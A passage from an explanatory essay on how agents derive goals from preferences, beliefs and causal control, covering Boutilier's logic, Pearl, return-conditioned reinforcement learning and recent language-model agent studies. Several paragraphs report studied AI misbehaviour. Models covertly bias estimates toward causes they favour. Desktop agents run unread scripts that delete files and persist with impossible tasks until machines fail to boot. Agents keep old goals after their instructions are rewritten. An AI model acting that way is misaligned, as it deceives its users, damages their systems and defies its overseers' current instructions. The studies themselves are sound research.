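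Asking in both orders answers part of this criticism. A model that always says "A" when it is indifferent picks each option 50% of the time, which counts as a tie, so this habit alone can't produce a stable ranking of countries. GPT-4o's ranking probably reflects a real tendency, but one the model acts on only when it isn't allowed to call the options equal. An agent that derived its goals from such a ranking would treat tie-breaks as preferences. The same doubt applies to *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, in which Arctotherium repeated the measurements on newer models with a similar method.

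It is also uncertain how far measured preferences affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that the choices of seven newer models are coherent, since the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

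| What differed between the two prompts | Which entry is counted | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high or low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort, or none | With the appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause mentioned | Harmful cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and larger differences in utility did not increase it. The effect of the appeal shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives, though they did not test the most advanced models.

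Their result for harmful causes suggests that a model's values can still affect its work, and *Value Leakage* (2026) claims that they do so without the model disclosing it. In its main test, a model estimates a quantity after learning that the researchers will donate to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. The bias is how far the estimates lean towards the good cause. This tests the effect of values more directly than essay quality does, because the estimate itself decides which cause receives the donation. The two results are compatible, because a model might shift an estimate towards an outcome without working harder for it.

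Language models also turn people's descriptions of what they want into numerical utilities for a planner. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that no single stable utility, measured in dollars, can reproduce the average judgments that models produce in this way. A designer who gets a preference ordering from a model should therefore ask it for the same comparison in several forms before relying on the ordering.

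### Objections to starting from preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong foundation for an AI system's aims, however well the system learns them. One of their objections is that people's choices depend on their mistakes as well as their wants. Standard models allow for random mistakes but not for systematic ones, such as misjudging small probabilities. A learning program could try to infer the mistakes too, but the paper cites Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that even favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones, including that a person is trying to frustrate their own preferences.

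They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A ranking records that Alice prefers vegetables but omits her reason, which an assistant would need to work out when the preference no longer applies. People may also be unable to weigh some of their values against each other, in which case a complete ranking contains comparisons they never made. Preferences change over time, sometimes because of the agent itself.

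Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow norms suited to their social role, such as the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these norms. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

Much of Boutilier's framework still works despite these objections. He says explicitly that the ordering can represent moral acceptability or a legal code instead of anyone's personal wishes, so it could come from the norms of a role. His definitions also work with a set of permissible rankings. If a person can't compare two values, the agent can adopt only the goals that follow under every permissible ranking, although it will then have fewer goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves mention CP-nets as a way to represent incomplete preferences. The objections are more damaging to most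 reward learning, which infers a complete ranking from people's choices. Norms can also contain hidden beliefs. For example, a rule that an assistant must not recommend drug doses rests on a belief about how often it gets them wrong, and people might want to change the rule if the assistant became more reliable.

### Whose preferences count

Deriving a goal requires one preference ordering over worlds, but an agent's actions often affect many people. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that even a fully transparent system with a well-specified objective can serve one group to the detriment of another. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected by the software have the least opportunity to correct it. He therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed,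 and regards this as a question for institutions more than for engineers. His argument suggests that the people affected should be able to challenge the choice of ordering, though it doesn't determine which one a designer should use.

Majority voting can't always combine people's rankings into one. Suppose three people rank the worlds x, y and z, from best to worst, as x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. These majority preferences form a cycle with no best world, so no goal can be derived from them. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. Numerical utilities avoid the cycle, but someone has to decide how to compare one person's numbers with another's.

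Mazeika and colleagues change a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced political bias, including in new scenarios. The simulation used profiles drawn from US census data, so no actual citizens deliberated or agreed to anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that adding up preferences may not reflect people's welfare or what they would accept as fair, and they favour procedures based on agreement.

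People's beliefs also make their preferences harder to learn. Two colleagues who both want a delivery to arrive on time may vote for different routes because they disagree about the traffic. Averaging their votes would average their forecasts, when the agent could check the traffic and give both of them what they want.

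## Deciding which beliefs to hold fixed

A derived goal depends on which beliefs the agent uses to rule out worlds. If it uses only what it has observed, it may plan for a lucky outcome it has no reason to expect. If it also uses its expectations, it may rely on some that are false.

### From known facts to ideal goals

Boutilier gives the agent a second ranking of worlds, from most to least normal. A default rule, written A ⇒ B, holds when B is true in all the most normal worlds where A is true. An example is "if it is cloudy, it normally rains". The agent then proceeds in three steps:

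1. Collect the known facts, KB (short for knowledge base).
2. Add everything that is true in all the most normal worlds where those facts hold. The result is the default closure, Cl(KB).
3. Find the most preferred worlds in which the whole default closure is true.

A proposition α is an ideal goal if and only if it is true in all the worlds found in step 3, which is written I(α | Cl(KB)).

In Boutilier's example, a robot must decide whether its owner should have an umbrella. It cannot rain without clouds, so there are six possible worlds, which the owner ranks as follows:

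| Rank | Weather | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry, cloudy or clear | no |
| 2 | Cloudy with rain | yes |
| 3 | Dry, cloudy or clear | yes |
| 4 | Cloudy with rain | no |

The robot knows only that it is cloudy. Clouds normally bring rain, so the default closure is "cloudy and rain". Only the worlds in ranks 2 and 4 fit this closure, and the better one has an umbrella, so the robot derives the goal of having an umbrella. A robot that skipped step 2 would leave the umbrella behind, because the best cloudy world is dry and has no umbrella.

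Suppose the robot then learns that it will not rain. This fact overrides the expectation, and the default closure becomes "cloudy and no rain". The worlds that fit are now in ranks 1 and 3, and the better one has no umbrella, so the goal has reversed although neither ranking has changed.

After step 2, the robot treats what it expects exactly like what it has observed. If it expects dry weather, it will leave the umbrella at home however badly its owner would suffer from getting wet, because a small chance of rain has no effect on the result. Boutilier acknowledges that his definition gives expectations priority over preferences, whereas standard decision theory weighs the two against each other.

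### Why a true condition does not yield a preference

We could add a rule to the logic that lets us infer "prefer B" from "if A, prefer B" and "A is true", which philosophers call factual detachment. Critics of similar logics of obligation argued that without this rule, we cannot derive actual obligations from conditional ones.

Boutilier rejects the rule because a conclusion that follows logically still follows when the agent learns more. If rain and I(umbrella | rain) together entailed a preference for an umbrella, they would still entail it after the robot learned that its owner was driving, even if the owner had also said that no umbrella is better when driving in the rain. Nobody could then state a preference that has exceptions. The rule also fails for the ordering in the table, even without driving. The best worlds in that ordering have no umbrella, so I(no umbrella) is true. On a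 rainy day, factual detachment would add I(umbrella), and no ordering can satisfy both.

Boutilier's procedure doesn't need the rule, because it uses only the best worlds in which the facts hold. He applies it to a standard puzzle about obligation. Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call to say she is coming, and if she doesn't, she ought not to call. She doesn't buy it. Ideally she should call, because she buys the ticket and calls in the best worlds overall. But in the best worlds where she has no ticket, she doesn't call, so she shouldn't call now.

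### From ideal goals to something to do

An agent always has infinitely many ideal goals, because everything that follows from an ideal goal is also an ideal goal. If the owner has an umbrella in all the best worlds, then "the owner has an umbrella or a hat" is true in them too. The facts in the default closure are also ideal goals, since they hold in every world the agent considers. So "it rains" is an ideal goal in the umbrella example, although nobody wants the robot to make it rain.

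Pursuing these goals one at a time could go badly, because an ideal goal is only a necessary condition for the best outcome. The robot could achieve "an umbrella or a hat" by bringing a hat, leaving its owner in the rain without an umbrella.

Boutilier therefore calls a proposition S a sufficient condition given X if S and X can be true together and every world where both are true is among the best worlds where X is true. Having an umbrella is sufficient given clouds and rain, because only one world has all three and it is the best of the rainy worlds. "It rains" is not sufficient, since it is also true in the worst world. He proves that making a sufficient condition true achieves every ideal goal, so the robot can bring the umbrella without working through the infinite set of goals.

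### Three meanings of "fixed"

Boutilier warns that ideal goals suit an agent only when its knowledge and expectations are "fixed and unchangeable". This can mean any of the following:

- The agent settles its beliefs before it consults its desires.
- The facts do not depend on which goal or action the agent chooses.
- The facts stay the same while the agent carries out its plan.

These assumptions can fail separately. A robot that reads the forecast impartially may still meet a shower that nobody predicted when it set out.

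### Settling beliefs before consulting desires

An agent that lets its desires influence its beliefs is engaging in wishful thinking. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason, 2010) treats both beliefs and desires as default rules. In one example, a hiker thinks it will rain, believes that rain will make her wet, and would rather not get wet. If that belief and her desire to stay dry had equal standing, she could just as well conclude that she would stay dry. In another example, a man has left his umbrella at home and would like to have it in an hour. If his desire could determine his belief about where the umbrella will be, his plan could be simply to wait.

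Thomason therefore applies a desire only when the agent's beliefs do not conflict with it. This settles both cases, but not a third, in which someone wants decaf coffee and knows that she can have it only if the café serves it. She has no other belief about what the café serves, so no belief conflicts with her desire, and she concludes that the café must serve decaf. To exclude this inference, Thomason also requires that the agent, once it has a plan, be able to show that the goal follows from its beliefs and the steps of the plan, without using its desires. A plan to order decaf meets this requirement if the agent already believes that the café serves it.

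Boutilier's procedure formally meets the requirement, because preferences play no part in the default closure. But if the closure leaves a relevant fact undecided, the procedure can have the same result as wishful thinking. Suppose the robot knows that it is cloudy and has no expectation about rain. The best cloudy world is dry, so the robot derives the goal of leaving the umbrella behind, just as if it had assumed good weather. An agent therefore needs a separate rule for relevant facts about which it has neither knowledge nor expectations.

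*The role of goals in belief selection* (Boella, da Costa Pereira et al., 2009) argues that goals may still influence beliefs in one situation, when the evidence supports two sets of beliefs equally. Its example is a politician who wants to be re-elected. He believes that a liberal policy and government spending each lower unemployment, and that lower unemployment wins elections. A trustworthy adviser then convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected. He must give up either the belief that a liberal policy lowers unemployment or the belief that lower unemployment wins elections, and he has no evidence for choosing between them. The table shows what happens in each case.

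| Belief he keeps | If lower unemployment does win elections | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lower unemployment wins elections | He raises spending and is re-elected | He raises spending in vain |
| A liberal policy lowers unemployment | He does nothing and loses | He does nothing and loses |

The politician would like the belief about liberal policy to be true, but keeping it for that reason would be wishful thinking. Boella and colleagues recommend keeping the belief about elections, because it gives him a chance of re-election in one case and leaves him no worse off in the other.

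This argument works only if re-election is all he cares about. If he also dislikes wasting public money, keeping the belief about elections makes him worse off if it is false, so he has to weigh that case against the one where it is true. The argument also gives him a reason to raise spending but not to believe that lower unemployment wins elections, so it gives him no reason to bet his savings on that. An agent that stored the result of the tie-break among its ordinary beliefs could later use it to make such a bet. Keeping both sets of beliefs and comparing plans under each would be safer, although Boella and colleagues point out that selecting one set saves computation.

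### When the facts depend on the choice

Boella and colleagues note that case-by-case reasoning of this kind can go wrong. Their example is a well-known fallacious argument for nuclear disarmament, which assumes that disarming has no effect on the chance of war. According to this argument, if there is a nuclear war, everyone will die whether or not the country is armed, so it might as well save the money. If there isn't a war, weapons are a waste, so the country should disarm in either case.

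Suppose a country loses 1 unit of value by keeping weapons and 100 units if there is a war. Disarming is better by 1 whether or not there is a war. But if the chance of war is 10% for an armed country and 50% for a disarmed one, the expected loss is 1 + 10 = 11 with weapons and 50 without them.

An agent that derives ideal goals can make the same mistake. For example, a country may expect peace because it is armed. If it puts "peace" in its default closure, the best worlds that remain are peaceful ones without weapons, so it derives the goal of disarming, which would remove its reason for expecting peace.

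Some beliefs that look similar are safe to hold fixed. Boutilier imagines a robot that finds its owner's office thermostat set high on an overcast day. The setting is a sign of rain, because the owner chose it the night before, when he expected rain. The robot should take this sign into account, and it can then turn the thermostat down without affecting the weather. Boutilier's simple model has to treat every link of this kind as evidence only, because each action in the model changes one proposition and nothing else. He accepts that a fuller theory would need to represent causes. An agent that confused evidence with causes could try to improve the weather by adjusting the thermostat, which is a simple case of tampering with the evidence.

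### When the facts change during the plan

The relevant facts may change while an agent is working, even if its own actions don't affect them. Rao and Georgeff describe the resulting trade-off in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (2013, first published in 1991). An agent that reconsiders its plan too rarely may keep following it after the reasons for it no longer hold. One that reconsiders constantly spends its time thinking instead of acting, and the world may change again before it decides.

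Recent language-model agents often fail to reconsider when they should. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 227 tasks in which a change partway through defeats the obvious plan. For example, an agent looks up the cheapest flight, and then the prices change before it books. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent has to recognize this and tell the user. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, succeeded in 35.39% of attempts. Hui and colleagues identify three recurring errors: acting on the old state of affairs, misjudging what has changed, and failing to check that the new plan worked. The overall score therefore doesn't measure outdated beliefs alone.

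*AdaExploreBench* (2026) gives a more direct measure by asking agents to describe how their environment works before and after a change. Agents gave identical descriptions both times in 36.3% of the eligible episodes, and the figure for the OpenAI model GPT-6-Luna was 65.6%. One likely reason is that the agents settled early on an incomplete account of the environment and so missed changes in the factors they had left out.

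Changes are also easy to miss when no one announces them. A user who has told an assistant that she cycles to work might later mention a broken leg without saying that she has stopped cycling. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 conflicts of this general kind. The benchmark tests whether a model detects that the earlier belief is out of date, rejects questions that assume it still holds, and acts on the new situation without a reminder.

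Agents can also keep pursuing a goal after the instruction that set it has been removed. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had a model maximize profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to make it minimize emissions for the next 10. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. No new message announced the change, so the models may not have noticed it, or may have given more weight to their own earlier actions than to the new instructions.

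An earlier experiment found that people, too, persist with a goal long after a better one is available. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared models with people and found that GPT-5 persisted even more strongly. Once it switched, it chose the best alternative as efficiently as people did, but it completed fewer goals on average. It therefore had more difficulty giving up the old goal than choosing a new one.

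### Assumptions that agents do not check

A belief can also be wrong from the start, particularly when the agent fills a gap in its instructions with a guess. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models that operate a desktop computer. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a directory. There are two scripts, and agents often pick one by its name and run it without reading it, which deletes all the files. The agent has in effect added "this script tidies files" to its default closure, although it could have checked by reading the script.

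In the 30 tasks with missing or ambiguous details, the models set out to act on an unsafe assumption 74.0% of the time and completed the action 42.6% of the time. In another 30 tasks, where the request was contradictory or impossible, they continued anyway 87.4% of the time. For example, some agents asked to create a 20,000 GB swap partition failed in the graphical interface, then tried terminal commands that sometimes left the machine unable to start. The percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced such behaviour. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

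An agent that lacks a necessary fact can ask for it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents received incomplete instructions for managing software systems. When they stopped without acting, they almost always asked a question or left the task undone without explanation, rather than refusing outright. One model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex software as in a rival program, possibly because Codex has an explicit tool for asking the user.

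In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope when a reasonable assumption is false. They took tasks that an agent can solve by typing commands, found an assumption behind a successful solution, and changed the environment to make it false. For example, if the solution wrote a file to a directory, they made that directory read-only. Every task remained solvable. On the largest of their three test sets, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Telling the models about the change in advance recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, so most of the difficulty came from the false belief rather than the altered task. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that defeated the original solution, so the drop measures how well agents recover rather than how often their assumptions fail.

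Agents often notice that something is wrong but don't revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognized the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1%. Training on altered environments can help. When Singh and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B partly on such environments, its success rate in new altered environments was 27.6%, compared with 11.1% after the same amount of ordinary training.

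Other researchers make the agent test its beliefs before it relies on them. In *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), the agent inspects the current state of the environment, corrects its beliefs and plans again, so it ends the task with a substantially more accurate picture of it. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter check. Before any action that would change something, the agent looks for evidence that the conditions for the action do not hold. If it finds any, it withholds the action and drafts another.

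Such checks can catch a wrong guess about a script or an outdated flight price, if the agent thinks to question the belief. They are less useful when the facts depend on the choice. A country considering disarmament can confirm that it is at peace, but it also has to ask whether the peace would last without its weapons, which requires a model of what its own actions change.

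## Separating what the agent can change from what it cannot

An agent should treat facts it can't change, like the weather, as fixed, and facts it can change, like whether a lamp is on, as open. It will accept the situation it finds if it treats too much as fixed, and aim for outcomes beyond its power if it treats too little as fixed.

### Three degrees of control

Boutilier divides the basic propositions into those the agent controls and those it doesn't. For each proposition it controls, the agent has one action that makes it true and another that makes it false, and neither action changes anything else. Every statement built from these propositions then belongs to one of three classes:

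- It is controllable if the agent can make it true and can also make it false, whatever the facts outside its control.
- It is influenceable if the agent can do this in at least some circumstances. Every controllable statement is therefore also influenceable.
- It is uninfluenceable if the agent can't do this in any circumstances.

Suppose a robot controls only the lamp in a room. Let A be "the lamp is on" and X be "the sun is shining in", so "A or X" means the room is lit.

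| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Sun shining in | lit | lit |
| No sun | lit | dark |

The robot decides whether the room is lit only when the sun isn't shining in, because sunlight lights the room whatever the robot does. "A or X" is therefore influenceable but not controllable, while A alone is controllable and X alone is uninfluenceable.

An agent can have control in this sense without knowing how to use it. "The lamp is on exactly when there is no sun" is controllable, because in any weather one setting of the lamp makes it true and the other makes it false. But a robot that can't see the window doesn't know which setting to choose. Boutilier also offers a shortcut, which counts a statement as controllable only if at least one of the smallest combinations of facts that make it true consists entirely of things the agent controls. Here the combinations are "lamp on, no sun" and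 "lamp off, sun". Both include the sun, so the shortcut wrongly classifies the statement as not controllable. A designer should therefore apply the definition itself.

### Complete-knowledge goals

Boutilier uses these classes to define a better kind of goal than the ideal goal:

1. Form the default closure, as for ideal goals.
2. Keep only the uninfluenceable propositions in the closure. This set is UI(KB).
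3. Find the most preferred worlds in which everything in UI(KB) is true.
4. Any controllable proposition that is true in all of these worlds is a complete-knowledge goal.

A proposition α is a complete-knowledge goal if and only if I(α | UI(KB)) holds and α is controllable. The name reflects the assumption that UI(KB) determines the truth value of every basic proposition outside the agent's control.

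### The office robot

In Boutilier's main example, a robot prepares an office before its owner arrives. It can bring coffee, bring tea, and turn the thermostat up or down. It knows that the sky is overcast, that the thermostat is low and that there is no coffee or tea yet. It expects rain because overcast skies normally bring it.

The owner prefers tea and a high thermostat setting on rainy days, and coffee and a low setting on dry days. The owner cares more about the drink than the temperature, and doesn't mind getting both drinks.

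| Rank | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea, thermostat high | Coffee, thermostat low |
| 2 | Tea, thermostat low | Coffee, thermostat high |
| 3 | No tea, thermostat high | No coffee, thermostat low |
| 4 | No tea, thermostat low | No coffee, thermostat high |

The default closure is "overcast, rain, thermostat low, no coffee, no tea". Only one world fits it, the office as the robot finds it, which is in rank 4. Every fact in the closure is an ideal goal, whatever the owner prefers, so the robot would bring no tea and would keep the thermostat low merely because it is low now. Limiting the ideal goals to those the robot can control doesn't help, because the robot controls the thermostat.

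To find its complete-knowledge goals, the robot keeps only "overcast" and "rain". Eight worlds fit these two facts, one for each combination of coffee, tea and thermostat setting. The best two have tea and a high thermostat setting, and differ only in whether there is coffee. The robot's goals are therefore tea and a high thermostat setting, and achieving them moves the office from rank 4 to rank 1. The robot could still bring coffee too. If the owner would dislike that, the designer can add a preference for exactly one drink or have the robot use as few actions as possible.

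The robot still has to take into account the facts it can't change. Suppose the owner also prefers clear skies to overcast ones. A robot that ignored everything it knew would find that the owner's most preferred worlds are dry and prepare the office for a sunny day.

The thermostat's present setting can still serve as evidence. In Boutilier's other version of the example, a high thermostat on an overcast day is a sign of rain. The robot uses the setting to predict rain in step 1, then drops it in step 2, which leaves "overcast" and "rain" as before. The goals are again tea and a high thermostat, but the thermostat is already high, so only the tea requires action. If the robot dropped the setting before step 1, it would not expect rain and would have no reason to choose tea.

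The thermostat setting is evidence about the weather only because the owner chose it. If the robot turns the thermostat up itself, forgets that it did so and applies the rule again, it will wrongly infer rain.

### Acting and observing

Pearl explains the difference between acting and observing with the example of wet ground. Someone who finds the ground wet during a drought has reason to think it has rained, but if they watered it themselves, the wet ground is no evidence of rain.

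Suppose that it rains on 5% of nights and that only rain or a hose can wet the ground. If nobody has used the hose, finding the ground wet raises the probability of rain from 5% to 100%, but watering the ground leaves it at 5%. Pearl writes P(ω | φ) for the probability of a world ω after the agent observes φ, and P_φ(ω) for its probability after the agent makes φ true. An agent that used P(ω | φ) to evaluate watering would wrongly treat it as a way to cause rain.

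Pearl also describes a conversation between two robots. One complains that it is too dark, and its companion advises it to push the light switch up. When told that the switch is already up, the companion advises pushing it down. This second piece of advice is sensible because a normal switch would have the light on when it is up, so this one must work the other way round.

To predict what pushing the switch down will do, the companion has to know which facts will stay true afterward. The switch will still work the wrong way round, but it will no longer be up and the room will no longer be dark. Adding "the switch is down" to the observations would produce a contradiction, because they include "the switch is up". Rankings of worlds by likelihood and preference don't contain this information. Goal derivation therefore also needs a causal model, which in this case records that the switch's position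 affects the light but not the type of switch.

Boutilier's division of propositions into controlled and uncontrolled is a very simple causal model. It is adequate for cases like tea and thermostats, where each action changes one thing. But if a designer lists "the switch is up" as controlled and "the room is dark" as uncontrolled, the robot will treat the darkness as fixed and have no reason to touch the switch.

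Boutilier's *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* had already proposed in 1993 that goals should be within the agent's control. Pearl commented that it remained to be seen whether that theory could easily represent causes. The rankings in Pearl's own theory do not record what an agent can control, so the theory implies that someone without an umbrella on a cloudy day ought to stop the rain. Pearl calls this advice useless and suggests adding to the causal model conditions that an agent must meet, at a cost, before its action has any effect.

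### The argument for disarmament

The argument for disarmament that Boella and colleagues take from Thomason and Horty fails if weapons reduce the chance of war by enough. These illustrative values show how much is enough:

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm | 100 | 10 |
| Arm | 90 | 0 |

Disarming is better by 10 whether or not war comes. But if arming cuts the chance of war from 0.5 to 0.1, its expected value is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81, compared with 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 for disarming. With the values in the table, arming is better whenever it lowers the chance of war by more than 1/9, or about 11 percentage points. If it lowers the chance by less than that, or makes war more likely, the country should disarm. So the argument's conclusion may be right in some cases, even though its reasoning is faulty.

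Figures on how often armed countries go to war would not show whether arming a country protects it. Armed countries might have fewer wars because weapons deter attackers, or because rich countries buy more weapons and also have fewer reasons to fight. In the second case, a country that armed itself would gain no protection.

The argument for disarming appears to follow from the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you ought to do something given C, and also ought to do it given not-C, you ought to do it without checking C. Pearl's theory keeps this principle but doesn't justify the argument, because one of the argument's premises can be false. In his theory, "given peace" means that the country observes peace and then acts. Disarming may end the peace, so a country at peace may have good reason not to disarm.

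War also fits poorly into Boutilier's classes, because a country can change the chance of war but can't decide whether one happens. Complete-knowledge goals therefore don't prevent the mistake if a designer lists war as uncontrolled.

### Conditioning on success

An agent can make a related mistake by copying whatever came before its past successes, which treats good luck as something it can bring about. Suppose a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average, while a safe option always pays 5. If the agent looks for what preceded each payoff of 10, it will find only the gamble. It will therefore gamble, and earn 4 less on average than it would from the safe option.

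Some AI agents choose their actions in much this way. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) proposed that any past behaviour can serve as an optimal example of how to achieve the result it achieved. Chen and colleagues used a similar idea in 2021 in the Decision Transformer, which chooses actions with the kind of neural network that language models use to predict text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it runs:

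1. The user sets a target for the total reward.
2. The network takes in the target and what has happened so far, and predicts the next action.
3. The agent performs this action and observes the reward and the new state.
4. The agent subtracts the reward from the target and returns to step 2.

After a loss, the subtraction raises the target. If the target is 10 and the agent loses 6, the new target is 16, which may require even more luck to reach.

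Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that more data does not solve the problem. In their gambling game, a safe action always pays 1. One of two gambles also pays 1 half the time, but loses 2.5 on average. The other gamble loses money on average too. Suppose the training records contain each action equally often. Among the records with a payoff of exactly 1, two-thirds come from the safe action and one-third from the gamble. An agent with a target of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, and its average payoff is

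2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

It would do this even with unlimited data, because selecting the records with a payoff of 1 removes all the failed gambles.

Paster and colleagues propose a method called ESPER. It first groups the records so that an episode's group reflects what the agent did but doesn't help to predict how the environment responded. It then calculates each group's average payoff and trains the agent to aim for an average instead of a single result. In the gambling game, a group can consist of all the records with the same action. The safe action then averages 1 and the gamble averages −2.5, so an agent given a target of 1 chooses the safe action.

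They compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a conventional method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

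Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to involve chance and ran each method only three times. The results show that the error can be serious and that ESPER can correct it, but they don't show how often the error occurs elsewhere. Most standard tests at the time involved little or no chance, which had hidden the problem.

*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) gives the agent a learned summary of the future instead of a target payoff. It warns that such a summary can itself contain information about chance events, which the agent cannot reliably reproduce. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) concludes that aiming for a total reward is unlikely to work as a general method. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this method provably finds the best behaviour when there is almost no randomness, the data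 cover expert behaviour, and the total reward identifies the best action.

Developers also commonly train language models by copying successes. They collect a model's answers, keep the good ones and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact imitation of this kind never lowers the success rate, although it may barely raise it. In the paper's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and an agent picks each equally often. Imitating its successes raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain it would get from always picking the better option.

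Russo's proof doesn't contradict the gambling failures, because a higher success rate can come with a lower average payoff. Suppose the agent choosing between the gamble and the sure 5 has tried each equally often, for an average payoff of 3. If success means a payoff of 10, imitating the successes raises the success rate from 5% to 10% but lowers the average payoff to 1. If success means a payoff of at least 5, imitation leads the agent to pick the sure 5 ten times out of eleven, for an average payoff of 4.64. Russo warns that counting only returns above a threshold as successes can make the improvement larger but may direct it at the wrong objective.

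When an agent's success depends on a website, a market or another person, luck in the environment can affect the result. Training the agent on its successful attempts will then also teach it choices that worked only by luck. This kind of luck plays no part while a language model is writing an answer, because each word it chooses is simply added to the text.

### Control shared among several agents

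In *Distribution of Goals Addressed to a Group of Agents* (2003), Cholvy and Garion extend Boutilier's theory to groups. They first drop his assumption that an agent that can make a fact true can also make it false, since an agent that can sand a door can't unsand it. They list the changes each agent can make, and treat a fact as fixed if no agent can undo it.

An agent's goals depend on which facts it is assumed to be able to change. Suppose a door is already sanded, and its owner wants it lacquered if it is sanded and not lacquered otherwise. Boutilier's theory treats sanding as something the agent can reverse. The owner hasn't said whether a sanded door is better than an unsanded one, so the agent can derive only conditional goals, such as "if the door is sanded, it is lacquered". Cholvy and Garion treat "sanded" as fixed, so the agent's goal is to lacquer the door.

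A group can make any change that one of its members can make, but what each member should do depends on the others. Suppose the owner wants a sanded door lacquered and an unsanded door covered with paper, but never both. The door is bare and unsanded. One agent, the lacquerer, can apply or remove lacquer. Another, the sander, can sand the door and can put up or take down paper. Their goals depend on what the sander commits to:

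| Sander's commitment | Lacquerer's goal | Sander's goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Not to sand the door | Leave it unlacquered | Put up paper |
| To sand the door | Lacquer it | Sand it and leave it unpapered |

Without a commitment, neither agent has a goal of its own, because the right finish depends on whether the sander sands the door. One agent's commitment gives the other a fact it can treat as fixed. If the sander commits to sanding and the lacquerer commits to not lacquering, the group cannot achieve its goal. The agents then have to revise their commitments, but Cholvy and Garion do not say how.

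They also assume that a central authority knows every agent's abilities and commitments, and that all the agents share the same correct beliefs. If two agents can sand the door, both may receive the goal of sanding it. If the sander breaks its commitment, the lacquerer could lacquer an unsanded door, so it is safer to treat a commitment as a forecast of another agent's behaviour. Unlike the weather, the other agent may react to what this agent does, as a hostile country may react to disarmament. The owner may react too, and an agent that can persuade its owner to like tea has some control over the preferences it is supposed to serve.

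### Testing a claimed ability

Before listing a result as something an agent can bring about, a designer can test how often it occurs with and without the agent's action. A high success rate when the agent acts isn't enough, because the result might have occurred anyway. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a delivery robot can get a missing part to arrive by 5 pm by calling a courier. The robot makes the call in 50 of 100 trials, chosen at random. The part arrives on time in 45 of the trials with a call and 43 of the trials without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the part had arrived on time in only 5 of the trials without a call, the robot would have a strong influence on the result, though not complete control.

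The trials also need to cover different circumstances. A robot that can switch a lamp on and off appears to have full control over whether the room is lit if it is tested only at night, and none if it is tested only on sunny days. The designer also needs to test separately whether the robot can make a statement true and whether it can make it false, as the sanded door shows. The designer should also check that the action doesn't change anything else that matters, because Boutilier's theory assumes this. Nobody can run such trials on weapons and wars, so a country has to rely on a causal model to estimate the effect of disarming.

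Records of past attempts can also help show what an agent controls. Paster and colleagues call a goal consistently achievable if an agent that pursues it always achieves it. They prove that, for agents that imitate past successes, this holds only if the environment behaved the same way in the successful attempts as it does in general. Suppose the lift was working in 99% of a robot's successful deliveries but only 80% of all its attempts. The robot's success then depended partly on the lift, so the robot should not list "the parts arrive on time" as something it controls.

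Russo provides a measure of how much an agent's choices matter, which he calls action-influence:

action-influence = (standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their average)²,

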